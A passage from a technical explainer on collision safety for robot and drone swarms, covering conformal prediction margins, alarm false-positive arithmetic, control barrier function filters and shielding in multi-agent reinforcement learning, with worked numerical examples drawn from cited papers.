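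Higher coverage needs more data. With nine past runs, the margin for 90% coverage is 30 centimetres. For 95%, the formula uses the tenth-smallest error, but there are only nine, so the margin is infinite. The designer needs at least 19 runs to get a finite one. A miss rate of one in 10,000 needs 9,999 runs. The stated coverage is an average over possible sets of past runs, so the true coverage from any one set can be lower. With nine runs, there is a 7% chance that the true coverage of the "80%" margin is below 60%.

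The same method can guarantee timely warnings. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) counts a failure as missed if the monitor hasn't raised an alert at least a set number of seconds beforehand. With 50 unsafe runs used for each version of the monitor, the measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. But if a controller fails in one run out of 10,000, collecting 50 failures takes about 500,000 ordinary runs.

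Coverage weakens when robots react to one another. If a drone starts using the 19-centimetre margin, it gives its neighbours more room, and they fly differently in response. The nine recorded errors come from runs before that change. The new run is no longer exchangeable with those runs, so 80% coverage is no longer guaranteed. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in groups of robots that update their margins.

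Binny and Dixit address this by recording new runs with the new margin, recalculating the margin, and repeating. If raising the margin by 10 centimetres changes the neighbours' behaviour enough to require another 5, which then requires another 2.5, and so on, the margin settles, but it may never settle if each change requires a larger one. In simulations with two and three robots, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

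Even a tiny change in a swarm's behaviour can affect how well a monitor works. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) calibrated a monitor on simulated swarms with a reference speed of 6 and tested it at 5.9. The monitor predicted whether one drone would clear the obstacles and reach its goal. The standard margin fell short of its 80% target, but a more cautious margin met it.

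The cautious margin allows for a specified amount of change between calibration and use. In one test with five drones and 500 calibration runs, the estimated change raised the margin from the 401st smallest error to the 487th. That estimate relied partly on data from the test flights, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. The drones also followed a fixed flocking rule, while a learned controller might respond much more strongly to a small change.

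### Most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose one decision in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor detects 99% of the dangerous decisions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. In a million decisions, 100 are dangerous and the monitor detects 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 safe decisions. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 0.98\%$$

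At 50 decisions a second, each drone would have a false alarm every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

The same arithmetic applies to Debbas and colleagues' network. In their test, 91% of its warnings were correct. If a tenth of the decisions in that test were dangerous, the network raised false alarms on about 1% of the safe ones. At that rate, fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct if only one decision in 10,000 were dangerous.

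Raising a monitor's detection rate usually raises its false-alarm rate too. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), a simulated robot was in collision for 0.06% of the time steps. A monitor that detected 96.6% of the collision cases had a false-alarm rate of 41.3%. Raising detection to 98.4% increased the false-alarm rate to 79.9%.

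*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports false alarms per minute, which is easier to relate to actual use. With one false alarm every two minutes, its monitor detected between 33.6% and 54.0% of collision episodes across four driving planners. With one every 30 seconds, it detected between 70.9% and 83.9%. The planned paths in this test ran into a new collision every 26 to 45 seconds. If collisions were a thousand times rarer, almost every alarm would be false.

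### Persistence checks and cheap responses

A persistence check raises an alarm only after several warnings in a row. If the monitor's errors are independent from one decision to the next, the probability of three false warnings in a row is one in a million, and the probability of three correct detections in a row is 97%. About 99% of the alarms that remain would be real.

In practice, a monitor's errors tend to persist, because a misleading sensor reading or an unusual formation lasts longer than one decision. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur in 0.25% of safe decisions, and only about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

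Waiting for two more checks takes 40 milliseconds at 50 checks a second, and drones closing at 20 metres per second get 0.8 metres closer in that time. At two checks a second, the wait takes one second, most of the spare time in the earlier example, and the drones get 20 metres closer. If the radio loses 40% of its messages, the chance of receiving three in a row is only 22%, so the monitor should accept, say, three warnings out of the last six messages.

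False alarms are easier to tolerate when the response to an alarm carries a small penalty. Suppose, as in the earlier reward example, that a collision subtracts 100 points and slowing down subtracts 0.05. If 0.98% of alarms are real and slowing down prevents the collision, responding to an alarm saves 0.98 points on average, almost 20 times the penalty for slowing down. An emergency stop that subtracts 5 points would lose more than it saves.

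The two methods work well together. A drone can slow down slightly at the first warning and brake hard only if the warning persists. If both drones slow from 10 to 8 metres per second, the distance they need for braking falls from 20 to 12.8 metres, which offsets part of the distance they travel while waiting.

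## How does a safety filter correct an unsafe command?

Unlike an alarm, a safety filter determines what the drone should do next. It corrects the command at every control step, commonly using a control barrier function.

### The barrier condition and the quadratic program

Let $h(x)$ be a function of the group's state $x$ that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

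$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\kappa(h)$$

Here $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. Deep inside the safe region, $h$ may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the edge. A group that starts in the safe region therefore stays there as long as its commands meet the condition. If a gust pushes the group outside, $h$ is negative, so $-\kappa(h)$ is positive and the condition requires $h$ to rise.

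Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, use $\kappa(h)=\gamma h^3$, where the designer chooses the positive number $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ lets the robots approach the edge faster. The paper models each robot as a point that can accelerate in any direction up to a limit. For such robots, the barrier condition is a linear inequality in the commands, so each pair of robots cuts the set of possible commands along a flat boundary and rules out one side. The filter then solves

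$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\|u_i-\hat u_i\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_{ij}u\le b_{ij}\ \text{for every pair},\quad \|u_i\|_\infty\le a_i$$

where $\hat u_i$ is the command that robot $i$'s own controller proposes, $u_i$ is the corrected command and $a_i$ is the robot's acceleration limit. This is a quadratic program, which means that it minimises a squared distance under linear limits, and a computer can solve it within one control step. If the proposed commands already meet every inequality, the solution leaves them unchanged.

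The filter doesn't use any information about how the original controller works. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a remotely operated swarm testbed that relies on this. The filter lets outside users run their own programs on the robots and changes a command only when a collision is imminent. In one demonstration, ten small robots swapped positions with the filter running.

### How fast two drones may approach each other

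The earlier braking condition also sets a speed limit. If two drones a distance $d$ apart must stay at least $D$ apart, and can brake at $a_i$ and $a_j$ without delay, their closing speed $v$ must satisfy

$$v\ \le\ \sqrt{2(a_i+a_j)(d-D)}$$

Wang and colleagues turn this limit into a barrier function by subtracting the actual closing speed from it. The closing speed is the rate of change of distance with the sign reversed, so

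$$h=\sqrt{2(a_i+a_j)(d-D)}+\dot d$$

The value of $h$ is the number of metres per second by which the pair is below its speed limit.

Suppose two drones are 2 metres apart, must stay at least 0.5 metres apart, and can each brake at 3 metres per second squared. Their closing speed limit is $\sqrt{2\times6\times1.5}=4.24$ metres per second if both brake and $\sqrt{2\times3\times1.5}=3$ metres per second if only one does. The table shows what the filter permits at different closing speeds when both drones cooperate and $\gamma=1$.

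| Closing speed (m/s) | $h$ (m/s) | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24 | Any command, even full acceleration towards each other |
| 2.5 | 1.74 | Combined acceleration towards each other of up to 1.8 m/s² |
| 3 | 1.24 | Combined braking of at least 2.3 m/s² |
| 4 | 0.24 | Combined braking of at least 5.6 m/s² |
| 4.24 | 0 | Only full braking by both, 6 m/s² |

The smallest correction can be unfair to a drone whose own command was safe. Suppose the drones are approaching each other at 3 metres per second, and the first drone's network commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared towards the second, whose network commands none. The pair needs a combined braking of 2.3 instead of an acceleration of 3, a change of 5.3. The sum of the squared corrections is smallest when each drone takes half of that change. The first drone then still accelerates towards the second at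 0.3, while the second has to brake at 2.7.

The braking formula assumes a drone can change its acceleration instantly. If both drones start to brake a tenth of a second late, the limit drops from 4.24 to about 3.7 metres per second. A real quadrotor also has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. Wang, Egerstedt and Ames (2017) adapted the method to teams of quadrotors. The formula also ignores swerving, so it is sometimes too cautious.

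### Neighbours that don't cooperate

The cooperative filter still rates two drones as safe when they are 2 metres apart and closing at 4 metres per second, because it assumes that both will brake. If the neighbour has no filter and keeps flying at the same velocity, that assumption is false, even though the program solves its equations correctly. The filtered drone needs 2.67 metres to cancel the closing speed on its own, but only 1.5 metres are available. Even if it brakes fully at once, the drones are still closing at 2.6 metres per second when they reach the half-metre minimum separation, and they collide.

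Wang and colleagues treat a moving obstacle as a robot that cannot brake. Only the filtered drone's braking then counts, which gives the lower limit of 3 metres per second. This version assumes the obstacle keeps a constant velocity. If a neighbour accelerates towards the drone as hard as the drone can brake, the closing speed stays constant, and no closing speed is safe until the neighbour reaches its top speed.

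*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) also describes a filter for this situation. It accepts a command only if the drone remains safe whatever the neighbour does next. Every drone therefore has to leave room for the worst manoeuvre its neighbours could make. In a dense swarm, where most neighbours cooperate, that would waste most of the space.

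### Sharing the duty to avoid

The quadratic program above needs one computer that receives every robot's proposed command. An earlier paper by the same team, *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016), removes that requirement by splitting each pair's inequality into two, one for each robot. The two add up to the original inequality, so it holds whenever both robots satisfy their own. Robot $i$'s share is $a_i/(a_i+a_j)$, where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two robots' acceleration limits, so the more agile robot does more of the avoiding.

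With equal limits, the two drones split the required 2.3 of combined braking, about 1.2 each. The drone whose network proposed accelerating now has to brake, and its neighbour brakes at 1.2 instead of 2.7. Neither drone needs the other's proposed command. But the total correction is larger than in the central solution (the sum of squared changes rises from 14.2 to 18.7), because the drones can't jointly search for the combination that minimizes it.

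Wang and colleagues tested an unequal split of the duty to avoid collisions, using three small wheeled robots that can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and a large one limited to 0.5. In each mixed pair, the small robot takes 80% of the duty. The four robots had to swap places across a rectangle. The small ones turned aside while the large one pushed ahead, and all four arrived. The paper documents only one run, which provides little evidence about the failure rate.

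A robot may not know how hard its neighbour can brake. Wang and colleagues prove that the method stays safe if each robot's estimate of this limit never exceeds the true value. A robot can start with the lowest limit in the group and raise its estimate when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder. If a drone in the running example assumes 1 metre per second squared instead of the true 3, its speed limit falls from 4.24 to 3.46 metres per second, which is slower than necessary but safe. If, however, a weak battery reduces the neighbour's braking to 1 and the filter still assumes 3, the filter permits 4.24 metres per second when only 3.46 is safe.

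The robots can also use different values of $\gamma$. In a two-robot simulation, the robot with the larger value kept to its straight line and the other went around it, so a designer can give some robots priority by giving them larger values.

A robot needs no inequality for robots that are far away. If the drones in the example fly at no more than 2 metres per second and $\gamma=1$, each can ignore any neighbour more than 3.8 metres away, according to the paper's formula. The computing load on each drone therefore depends on the number of drones nearby rather than the size of the group.

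### Three safe pairs can make an unsafe trio

Suppose three drones are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with 2-metre sides, all flying toward its centre, with each pair closing at 4 metres per second. Each pair is in the state shown in the table's fourth row, where $h$ is 0.24 and the pair needs 5.64 metres per second squared of combined braking out of the 6 available.

But no drone can accelerate directly away from two neighbours at once. Its best option is to accelerate away from the centre of the group, 30 degrees off the line through each neighbour. If its limit is 3 metres per second squared in any direction, it contributes $3\cos30^\circ=2.6$ to the separating acceleration of each pair. The total for each pair is then 5.2, less than the required 5.64, and no other combination of commands meets the requirement for all three pairs. The quadratic program therefore has no solution,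 although all three barrier functions are positive.

If the drones brake away from the centre anyway, they stop 46 centimetres apart, just short of the required 50. They could keep the separation by all turning to the same side, like cars on a roundabout, but the pairwise braking conditions don't allow that manoeuvre.

When the program has no solution, Wang and colleagues' 2017 method switches to emergency braking. The triangle example shows that braking has to begin before the pairwise limits require it, because by then even the best braking is slightly too late.

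Choi and colleagues call such a region a "leaky corner". Every pair of robots in it is safe, but the group can no longer avoid violating at least one constraint. In their example, air taxis have to keep flying forwards, so they can't escape by stopping. Two of them avoid each other, but when a third joins, also at a safe distance from each of the others, the aircraft break the minimum separation even though all three try to avoid it. To find every leaky corner, an engineer would have to analyse all the aircraft together, and the computation grows too fast with their number to be practical.

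Deadlock is the other result of conflicting demands. Suppose two robots meet exactly head-on, each with a goal behind the other. The inequality constrains only acceleration along the line between them, so the filter cancels the forward part of each command and leaves the sideways part at zero. Both robots stop and stay there, while still satisfying the safety condition.

In 2016, Wang and colleagues observed deadlocks among several robots. Their later method detects deadlocks and nudges the robots in a consistent direction, an idea they took from traffic rules. In a test on wheeled robots whose original controllers were designed to make them collide, all the robots reached their goals.

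### The layered method

Choi and colleagues try to keep the group out of situations where the filter can fail. Their method has three layers. A trained policy avoids crowded situations, a selection rule picks the most dangerous neighbour, and a filter corrects the command with respect to that neighbour.

The filter uses a more exact barrier function than the braking formula. For every relative state of two aircraft, a program computes the greatest minimum distance that the pair can still achieve if both manoeuvre as well as possible:

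$$V=\max_{\text{manoeuvres}}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ d(t),\qquad B=V-r_{\text{safety}}$$

The barrier function $B$ is positive as long as some pair of manoeuvres keeps the required separation $r_{\text{safety}}$. These manoeuvres include turns as well as braking, which matters for an air taxi that can't fly slower than 60 knots. Computing $B$ took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and this is done before the flight. In the air, both aircraft solve the same small optimization problem for the pair, and each carries out its own half of the solution.

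The selection rule compares $B$ for all neighbours in view and passes only the neighbour with the lowest value to the filter. With one constraint at a time, constraints can't conflict inside the program, but the filter ignores all other neighbours. It also assumes that the two drones select each other. If drone 1 corrects for drone 2 while drone 2 corrects for drone 3, drone 2 may not make its share of the correction needed to avoid drone 1.

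The policy is trained to make such situations rare. The conflict range is the distance beyond which a drone is safe from a neighbour even if that neighbour behaves as badly as possible. A drone can provably avoid all its neighbours if it is safe from each one considered separately and at most one is within this range, because the neighbours outside the range can keep clear on their own. The policy therefore loses reward during training when two or more neighbours are inside the range and approaching. The proof covers only conflicts involving that drone, so two of its neighbours may still get in each other's way.

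The range in the drone experiments also looks too short for the proof. The paper sets it at 1 metre for drones that fly at up to 1 metre per second and brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. Two such drones meeting head-on at top speed must start braking 2.5 metres apart to stop with the required half-metre between them, even if both brake. A 1-metre range can't support a worst-case guarantee, though it may work well as a training signal at the lower speeds the drones usually flew.

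The team compared the method with two others in simulation, with 25 runs per setting. The first is a filter based on a hand-designed exponential barrier function that ignores limits on acceleration. The second is DG-PPO, by Zhang and colleagues, which trains a policy and a barrier function together. All three trained with four drones. In the test with eight, the drones started in one line and had to reach randomly ordered goals in a parallel line.

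| Method | Near-collisions, 4 drones | Goals reached, 4 drones | Near-collisions, 8 drones | Goals reached, 8 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered method | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Exponential barrier filter | 0% | 100% | 8.8% | 93% |
| DG-PPO | 0.04% | 96% | 9.1% | 100% |

The near-collision figures are the share of recorded moments, not of runs, in which two drones are less than half a metre apart. A drone of this type is about 9 centimetres wide, so most of these moments needn't involve contact. Twenty-five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, although Choi and colleagues write that their method "guarantees 100% safety" with more drones.

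The air-taxi simulations were harder, and the method did not reach zero in them. In one scenario, eight aircraft merge into a single corridor towards San Francisco. In the other, a total of 16 aircraft fly through two crossing corridors. The required separation was 1,500 feet, and each result again comes from 25 runs.

| Scenario | How the policy trained | Mean travel time (s) | Near-collisions |
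|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Without filter or penalty | 675.6 | 0.055% |
| Merging | With filter | 617.9 | 0.042% |
| Merging | With filter and crowding penalty | 450.5 | 0.021% |
| Crossing | Without filter or penalty | 987.4 | 0.058% |
| Crossing | With filter | 780.5 | 0.129% |
| Crossing | With filter and crowding penalty | 660.8 | 0.056% |

The full method shortened travel by a third in both scenarios. It reduced near-collisions by more than half where the aircraft merged, but made almost no difference where they crossed. Training with the filter alone more than doubled the near-collisions at the crossing. The evidence for greater efficiency is therefore stronger than the evidence for greater safety.

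A penalty that is too broad makes the policy overly cautious. In simulations with six small drones and three waypoints each, Choi and colleagues compared their own penalty with one applied whenever the filter changed the policy's command. The broader penalty reduced the share of cases with more than one neighbour within the conflict range from 15.1% to 6.9%, but it also reduced the average number of waypoints the drones passed from 2.42 to 1.74.

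In the hardware test, three small drones had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the layered method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second flight took longer because the filter held one drone back from a crowded waypoint, and that drone had to fly round again. In both flights the filter was active and the drones avoided one another, so the comparison measures delay. Cameras supplied all positions, and the drones manoeuvred only in the horizontal plane.

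### Allowing for uncertain positions

The filters described so far treat the measured positions as exact. Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues (2023), in *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning*, account for uncertainty by limiting the probability of a collision. They train their network to fly a single drone past obstacles, with no other drones present. A central computer then predicts one second of flight for every drone, in ten steps, and changes the plans as little as possible while keeping each collision risk below a set limit. The drones carry out the first step, and the computer repeats the process.

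For two drones with a radius $r$, the limit becomes a minimum distance between their predicted positions:

$$\bar d\ \ge\ 2r+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\beta)$$

Here $\bar d$ is the predicted separation along a chosen direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in that separation, $\beta$ is the permitted risk, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the risk into a number of standard deviations of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Safaoui and colleagues allow each pair a 1% risk over the one-second plan, or 0.1% per step, which corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations. If each drone's position is uncertain by 1 centimetre, $\sigma$ is 1.4 centimetres and the margin is 4.4 centimetres.

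The bound applies to one pair at one step, and it is much weaker over a whole flight. Six drones form 15 pairs, and a 20-second flight has 200 steps, so the permitted risks add up to 15 × 200 × 0.001 = 3. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this total places no limit on the risk of a collision during the flight. The real risk is far lower, because most pairs are far apart most of the time. To limit the risk among all pairs to 1% per flight, the designer would need a margin of 4.5 standard deviations, or 6.4 centimetres.

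The calculation for the extra two centimetres of margin depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where real errors are least likely to be Gaussian. The method also assumes that the designer knows the size of the errors, that the errors average zero and that the drones respond linearly to commands. If the true position error is 2 centimetres instead of 1, the 4.4-centimetre margin permits a risk of 6% per step instead of 0.1%.

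Safaoui and colleagues note that a designer who knows the mean and spread of the errors but not the shape of their distribution can use a more general bound. At a risk of 0.1%, this bound requires 31.6 standard deviations, which increases the margin to 45 centimetres. Six drones would hardly have room for that margin in the 3-by-3-metre test area with its seven obstacles. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo et al., 2020) instead assumes only that the errors never exceed some maximum.

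The program also has to avoid leading the drones into a state where the next program has no solution. Safaoui and colleagues therefore require each one-second plan to end in a state from which the drones can probably still avoid one another and the obstacles. To keep the problem tractable, they ignore random errors beyond the plan's end. With this requirement, 99 of 100 simulated runs succeeded, compared with 92 without it. When the team replaced the learned plans with a conventional optimiser that steers straight for the goals, only 55 runs succeeded without the requirement, and with it the optimiser failed in every run because of numerical problems.

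The failures include both collisions and runs in which the solver broke down, and the paper doesn't report them separately. With one failure in 100 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%.

In the real test, six drones flew at the same height among the obstacles, and none touched each other. When the original commands came from a simple controller that ignores obstacles, the filter again prevented collisions, but one drone typically got stuck between two obstacles. A filter can therefore keep a poor controller safe without getting every drone to its goal. Even with the learned policy, a drone simulated on its own failed to reach its goal within 80 seconds from just under 2% of starting positions.

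### Barrier functions that a network learns

Wang and colleagues derived their barrier function by hand, and Choi and colleagues computed theirs for two aircraft at a time. Neither approach extends easily to large groups with complicated dynamics, so other teams train a neural network to compute $h$.

A graph control barrier function treats each robot as a point in a graph, linked to every neighbour in sensor range. Every robot uses the same neural network, which combines the information from all of its links, however many there are, into one value of $h$. Engineers can therefore train the network with a few robots and use it with many. Training pushes $h$ above zero in sampled safe states and below zero in unsafe ones, and penalises commands that make $h$ fall too fast. GCBF+, by Zhang and colleagues, is a well-known version, and DG-PPO extends the idea to robots whose equations of motion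 the designer doesn't know.

Because training samples only some states, a learned barrier can be wrong in others. Suppose the learned $h$ is wrong in one state out of 10,000, independently each time. Four robots that each take 500 steps pass through 2,000 states in a run, so they have an 18% chance of meeting at least one error. With eight robots the chance is 33%, and with 64 it is 96%. Most of these errors would be harmless because the robots would be well inside the safe region, but near its edge a small error matters. In the two-drone example, a network that overestimates $h$ by 0.3 metres per second permits a closing speed of 4.54 metres per second, and the drones stop 28 centimetres apart instead of 50.

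Larger groups can also produce formations that never occurred in training. Choi and colleagues note that the work on graph barrier functions doesn't explicitly examine how the network learns to handle several constraints at once. A learned barrier can therefore have leaky corners too, unless its training included enough examples of them.

In Choi and colleagues' comparison, DG-PPO's near-collisions rose from 0.04% of recorded moments with four drones to 9.1% with eight. Group size may not account for all of this rise, because the eight drones also flew a different and more demanding course. Learning can't be the whole explanation either, because the hand-designed exponential filter got worse by almost as much. Choi and colleagues trained DG-PPO themselves, with the same number of simulation steps as their own policy. In tests by DG-PPO's developers, its safety rates were close to 100%.

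Def-MARL's result with 512 robots at an unchanged density suggests that safety depends on the space around each robot as well as the number of robots. A safety rate for a large group is hard to interpret unless the paper also states how much space each robot had.

Engineers can check a learned barrier after training, either by testing many states or by trying to prove the condition for the whole network. Choi and colleagues describe certifying learned safe regions as an open research problem. Until someone solves it for groups of this size, a learned barrier needs the same kind of testing as the policy it corrects, and a test record with no failures is subject to the same statistical limits.

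## How are shields built when robots choose among a few actions?

If robots move between the cells of a grid and choose among a few actions, a computer can build a shield by going through every state in advance and working out which actions are safe there. For a learned barrier function, it samples only some of the states.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shielding for single agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended it to groups.

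### Two robots in a corridor

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues explain their method with a blue and an orange robot in a corridor of six cells. Each robot can move left, move right or stay, so the pair has nine joint actions. Suppose the blue robot is on the left and the distance between robots in neighbouring cells is 1.

The engineer starts with a finite model, which lists the possible states and every outcome that each joint action can have. Away from the ends of the corridor, the distance between the robots is enough to describe the state. The engineer then states the safety rule, which is that the robots must never share a cell or swap cells. Both research teams write these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "next" and "until".

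A program combines the model and the rule into a game. In each round the robots choose their actions, and the environment picks any outcome that the model permits. The robots win if they never break the rule. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every outcome in the model, however unlikely.

To solve the game, the program starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that satisfy the rule, and shrinks it repeatedly:

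$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k:\ \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } W_k\,\}$$

When a pass removes no more states, the remaining states form the winning region, from which the robots can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action if all its outcomes lie in that region.

In the corridor, every state with the robots in different cells is in the winning region, because both can stay where they are. At distance 3 or more, the shield allows all nine joint actions. At distance 2, it forbids the one that moves both robots into the cell between them. At distance 1, it forbids three: blue moving right while orange stays, orange moving left while blue stays, and the two robots swapping cells.

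The game is more useful when a robot can't stop immediately. Suppose the orange robot is parked, and the blue robot can either go forward one cell or stop. If blue was moving when it chose to stop, it may slide one more cell.

| Distance to orange | Blue at rest | Blue moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No safe action |
| 2 | Stop | Stop |
| 3 or more | Go or stop | Go or stop |

If blue is moving at distance 1 from orange, it may slide into orange whichever action it takes, so the first pass removes that state. The shield therefore forbids blue from setting off at distance 2, even though that step itself wouldn't cause a collision.

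Alshiekh and colleagues give another example of a shield acting before a limit is reached, using a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres can flow in each second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. The complete game has 602 states.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of the safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. More recent papers call them pre-shields and post-shields.

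A pre-shield needs a policy that can choose from a changing list of allowed actions. A post-shield works with any finished policy, but someone must decide which safe action to substitute. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists several options, including braking, the action with the lowest risk, and the safe action that the policy values most. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy rank its preferred actions so the shield can take the first safe one.

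The shield's choice of substitute action affects whether a robot reaches its goal. If the blue robot keeps trying to pass the parked orange robot and the shield keeps substituting a step backwards, blue will move back and forth indefinitely. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) warn of such oscillations, and of robots getting stuck, in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield checks several steps ahead and, when it finds a danger, simulates the alternatives to find a safe action that also makes progress.

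### One shield for the whole group

A central shield receives every robot's proposed action. If the combination is unsafe, the shield designed by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues replaces it with a safe one that changes as few robots' actions as possible. For example, if a blue robot stays still and an orange robot tries to drive into it, the shield changes only the orange robot's action.

The team tested the shield with two robots on four grid maps. Without the shield, robots trained with the better of two learning methods still had 0.2 to 0.9 collisions after training, apparently per ten runs. There were no collisions during or after training when the shield was used. The shielded robots also needed fewer steps on three of the four maps. Raising the collision penalty instead did not reliably prevent collisions, and robots trained with the weaker learning method stopped trying to reach their targets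 on two maps.

The program failed to build a central shield for more than two robots on these maps. For $n$ robots with five actions each on a map of $m$ cells, it has to check up to $m^n\times5^n$ combinations of state and joint action. On a grid of 100 cells, that is 250,000 for two robots, 62.5 billion for four and about $4\times10^{21}$ for eight.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided the map into blocks and gave each block its own shield, which they call factored shielding. A robot can cross a border only if the shield for its current block allows it to leave and the shield for the next block allows it to join. Otherwise, it stays put. The first shield must also keep other robots out of the robot's cell until it has left.

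In two simulated tasks with four robots, unshielded training produced about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 runs, and training with the block shields produced none. But in the two-robot tests, robots took longer with block shields than with a central shield on all four maps. An engineer also has to draw the blocks by hand. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* describes shields that merge when robots come close and split when they separate.

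### A separate shield for each robot

Block shields still have to see the proposed actions of all the robots in their block. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes that need by splitting a central shield into one shield per robot. Each robot gets its own list of allowed actions, and every combination of one action from each list must be safe. The program starts from one safe joint action and adds actions to the lists one at a time, as long as no combination becomes unsafe.

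Splitting the central shield into a separate list of allowed moves for each robot rules out some safe joint actions. At distance 2, the central shield allows eight joint actions. Blue's list can include all three moves only if orange's list omits "left", which leaves six joint actions. Orange then can't enter the cell between them from this position, even if blue has stopped permanently.

At distance 1, the central shield allows six joint actions, and the largest pair of lists allows four. Under these lists, blue may move left or stay, and orange may stay or move right. The robots can no longer drive in convoy, because blue can't follow orange unless orange is certain to move.

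Melcer and colleagues report that robots with separate shields performed about as well as those with a central shield in several tasks. In a poster, Melcer (2024) reports that shielded robots had no collisions on grid tasks, one of which includes momentum, while robots trained without a shield had thousands.

The method begins with a central shield, so splitting the shield doesn't avoid the exponential computation needed to build it. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) puts the robots in an order, and each robot's shield may rely on guarantees about how robots earlier in the order will behave.

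*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lets robots make promises to each other in both directions. A contract consists of one promise per robot, and a program proves in advance that the promises together keep the group safe. If orange promises to move right whenever blue is directly behind it, blue may follow, and the convoy becomes possible again. During training, the robots try different proven contracts and learn which brings the highest reward. A contract still gives each robot a separate list of allowed actions in each state, so in any one state it can allow a convoy to the right or to the left, but not both.

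### Robots that see only part of the grid

Separate lists work only if each robot knows which state the group is in. Suppose orange sees one cell in each direction. It can't tell whether blue is at distance 2, where orange's list omits "left", or at distance 5, where moving left is harmless. Without memory, orange must never move left while blue is out of sight. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), Melcer and colleagues extended their method to robots that observe different things.

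*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) adds memory to each robot's shield. The shield tracks which group states fit what the robot has seen so far and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. In one example, two blind robots reach their targets safely because their shields follow a fixed timetable from a known start.

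The table shows Yang and Yoshida's results for their less cautious shield on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles, which leaves seven free cells. The robots chose at random among the available actions. The shield fails when it can't offer any action that is certain to be safe.

| Robots | How far each robot sees | Collision | Shield failure | All robots arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No shield | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
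| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | Nothing | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | No shield | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The zeros in the collision column don't establish that real robots would avoid collisions. A real robot has to do something when its shield fails, and staying put may not be safe if a neighbour is moving towards it. Yang and Yoshida also count a collision only when two robots end a step in the same cell, so they would not count two robots that swap cells, which would crash in a real aisle. The more cautious shield never failed, but it mostly kept the robots where they were, and both arrived in only about 5% of the two-robot runs.

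### Priority rules for warehouse grids

A warehouse may have hundreds of robots, far too many for a joint game. If they all report their proposed moves to one computer, a priority rule can serve as a collision shield that needs much less computation. The computer cancels a robot's move if a robot with higher priority wants the same cell, if the robot now in that cell isn't leaving, or if the two would swap. A robot whose move is canceled stays put and may block another robot, so the computer repeats the check until nothing changes, which takes at most one pass per robot.

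Suppose robots A and B both want the same empty cell, and C wants B's current cell. A has priority, so B waits, and on the next pass C must wait too. The final moves cause no collision, because in the worst case every robot stays where it is.

The rule can still leave two robots deadlocked head-on in a narrow aisle. A stronger rule lets the robot with priority force the other to back up until it can step aside, which works unless the robot backing up is in a dead end. In Yang and Yoshida's tests, no robots collided under any of the shields, but the share of runs in which all the robots arrived ranged from under 1% to 92.9%.

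### Why a small risk at each step can add up

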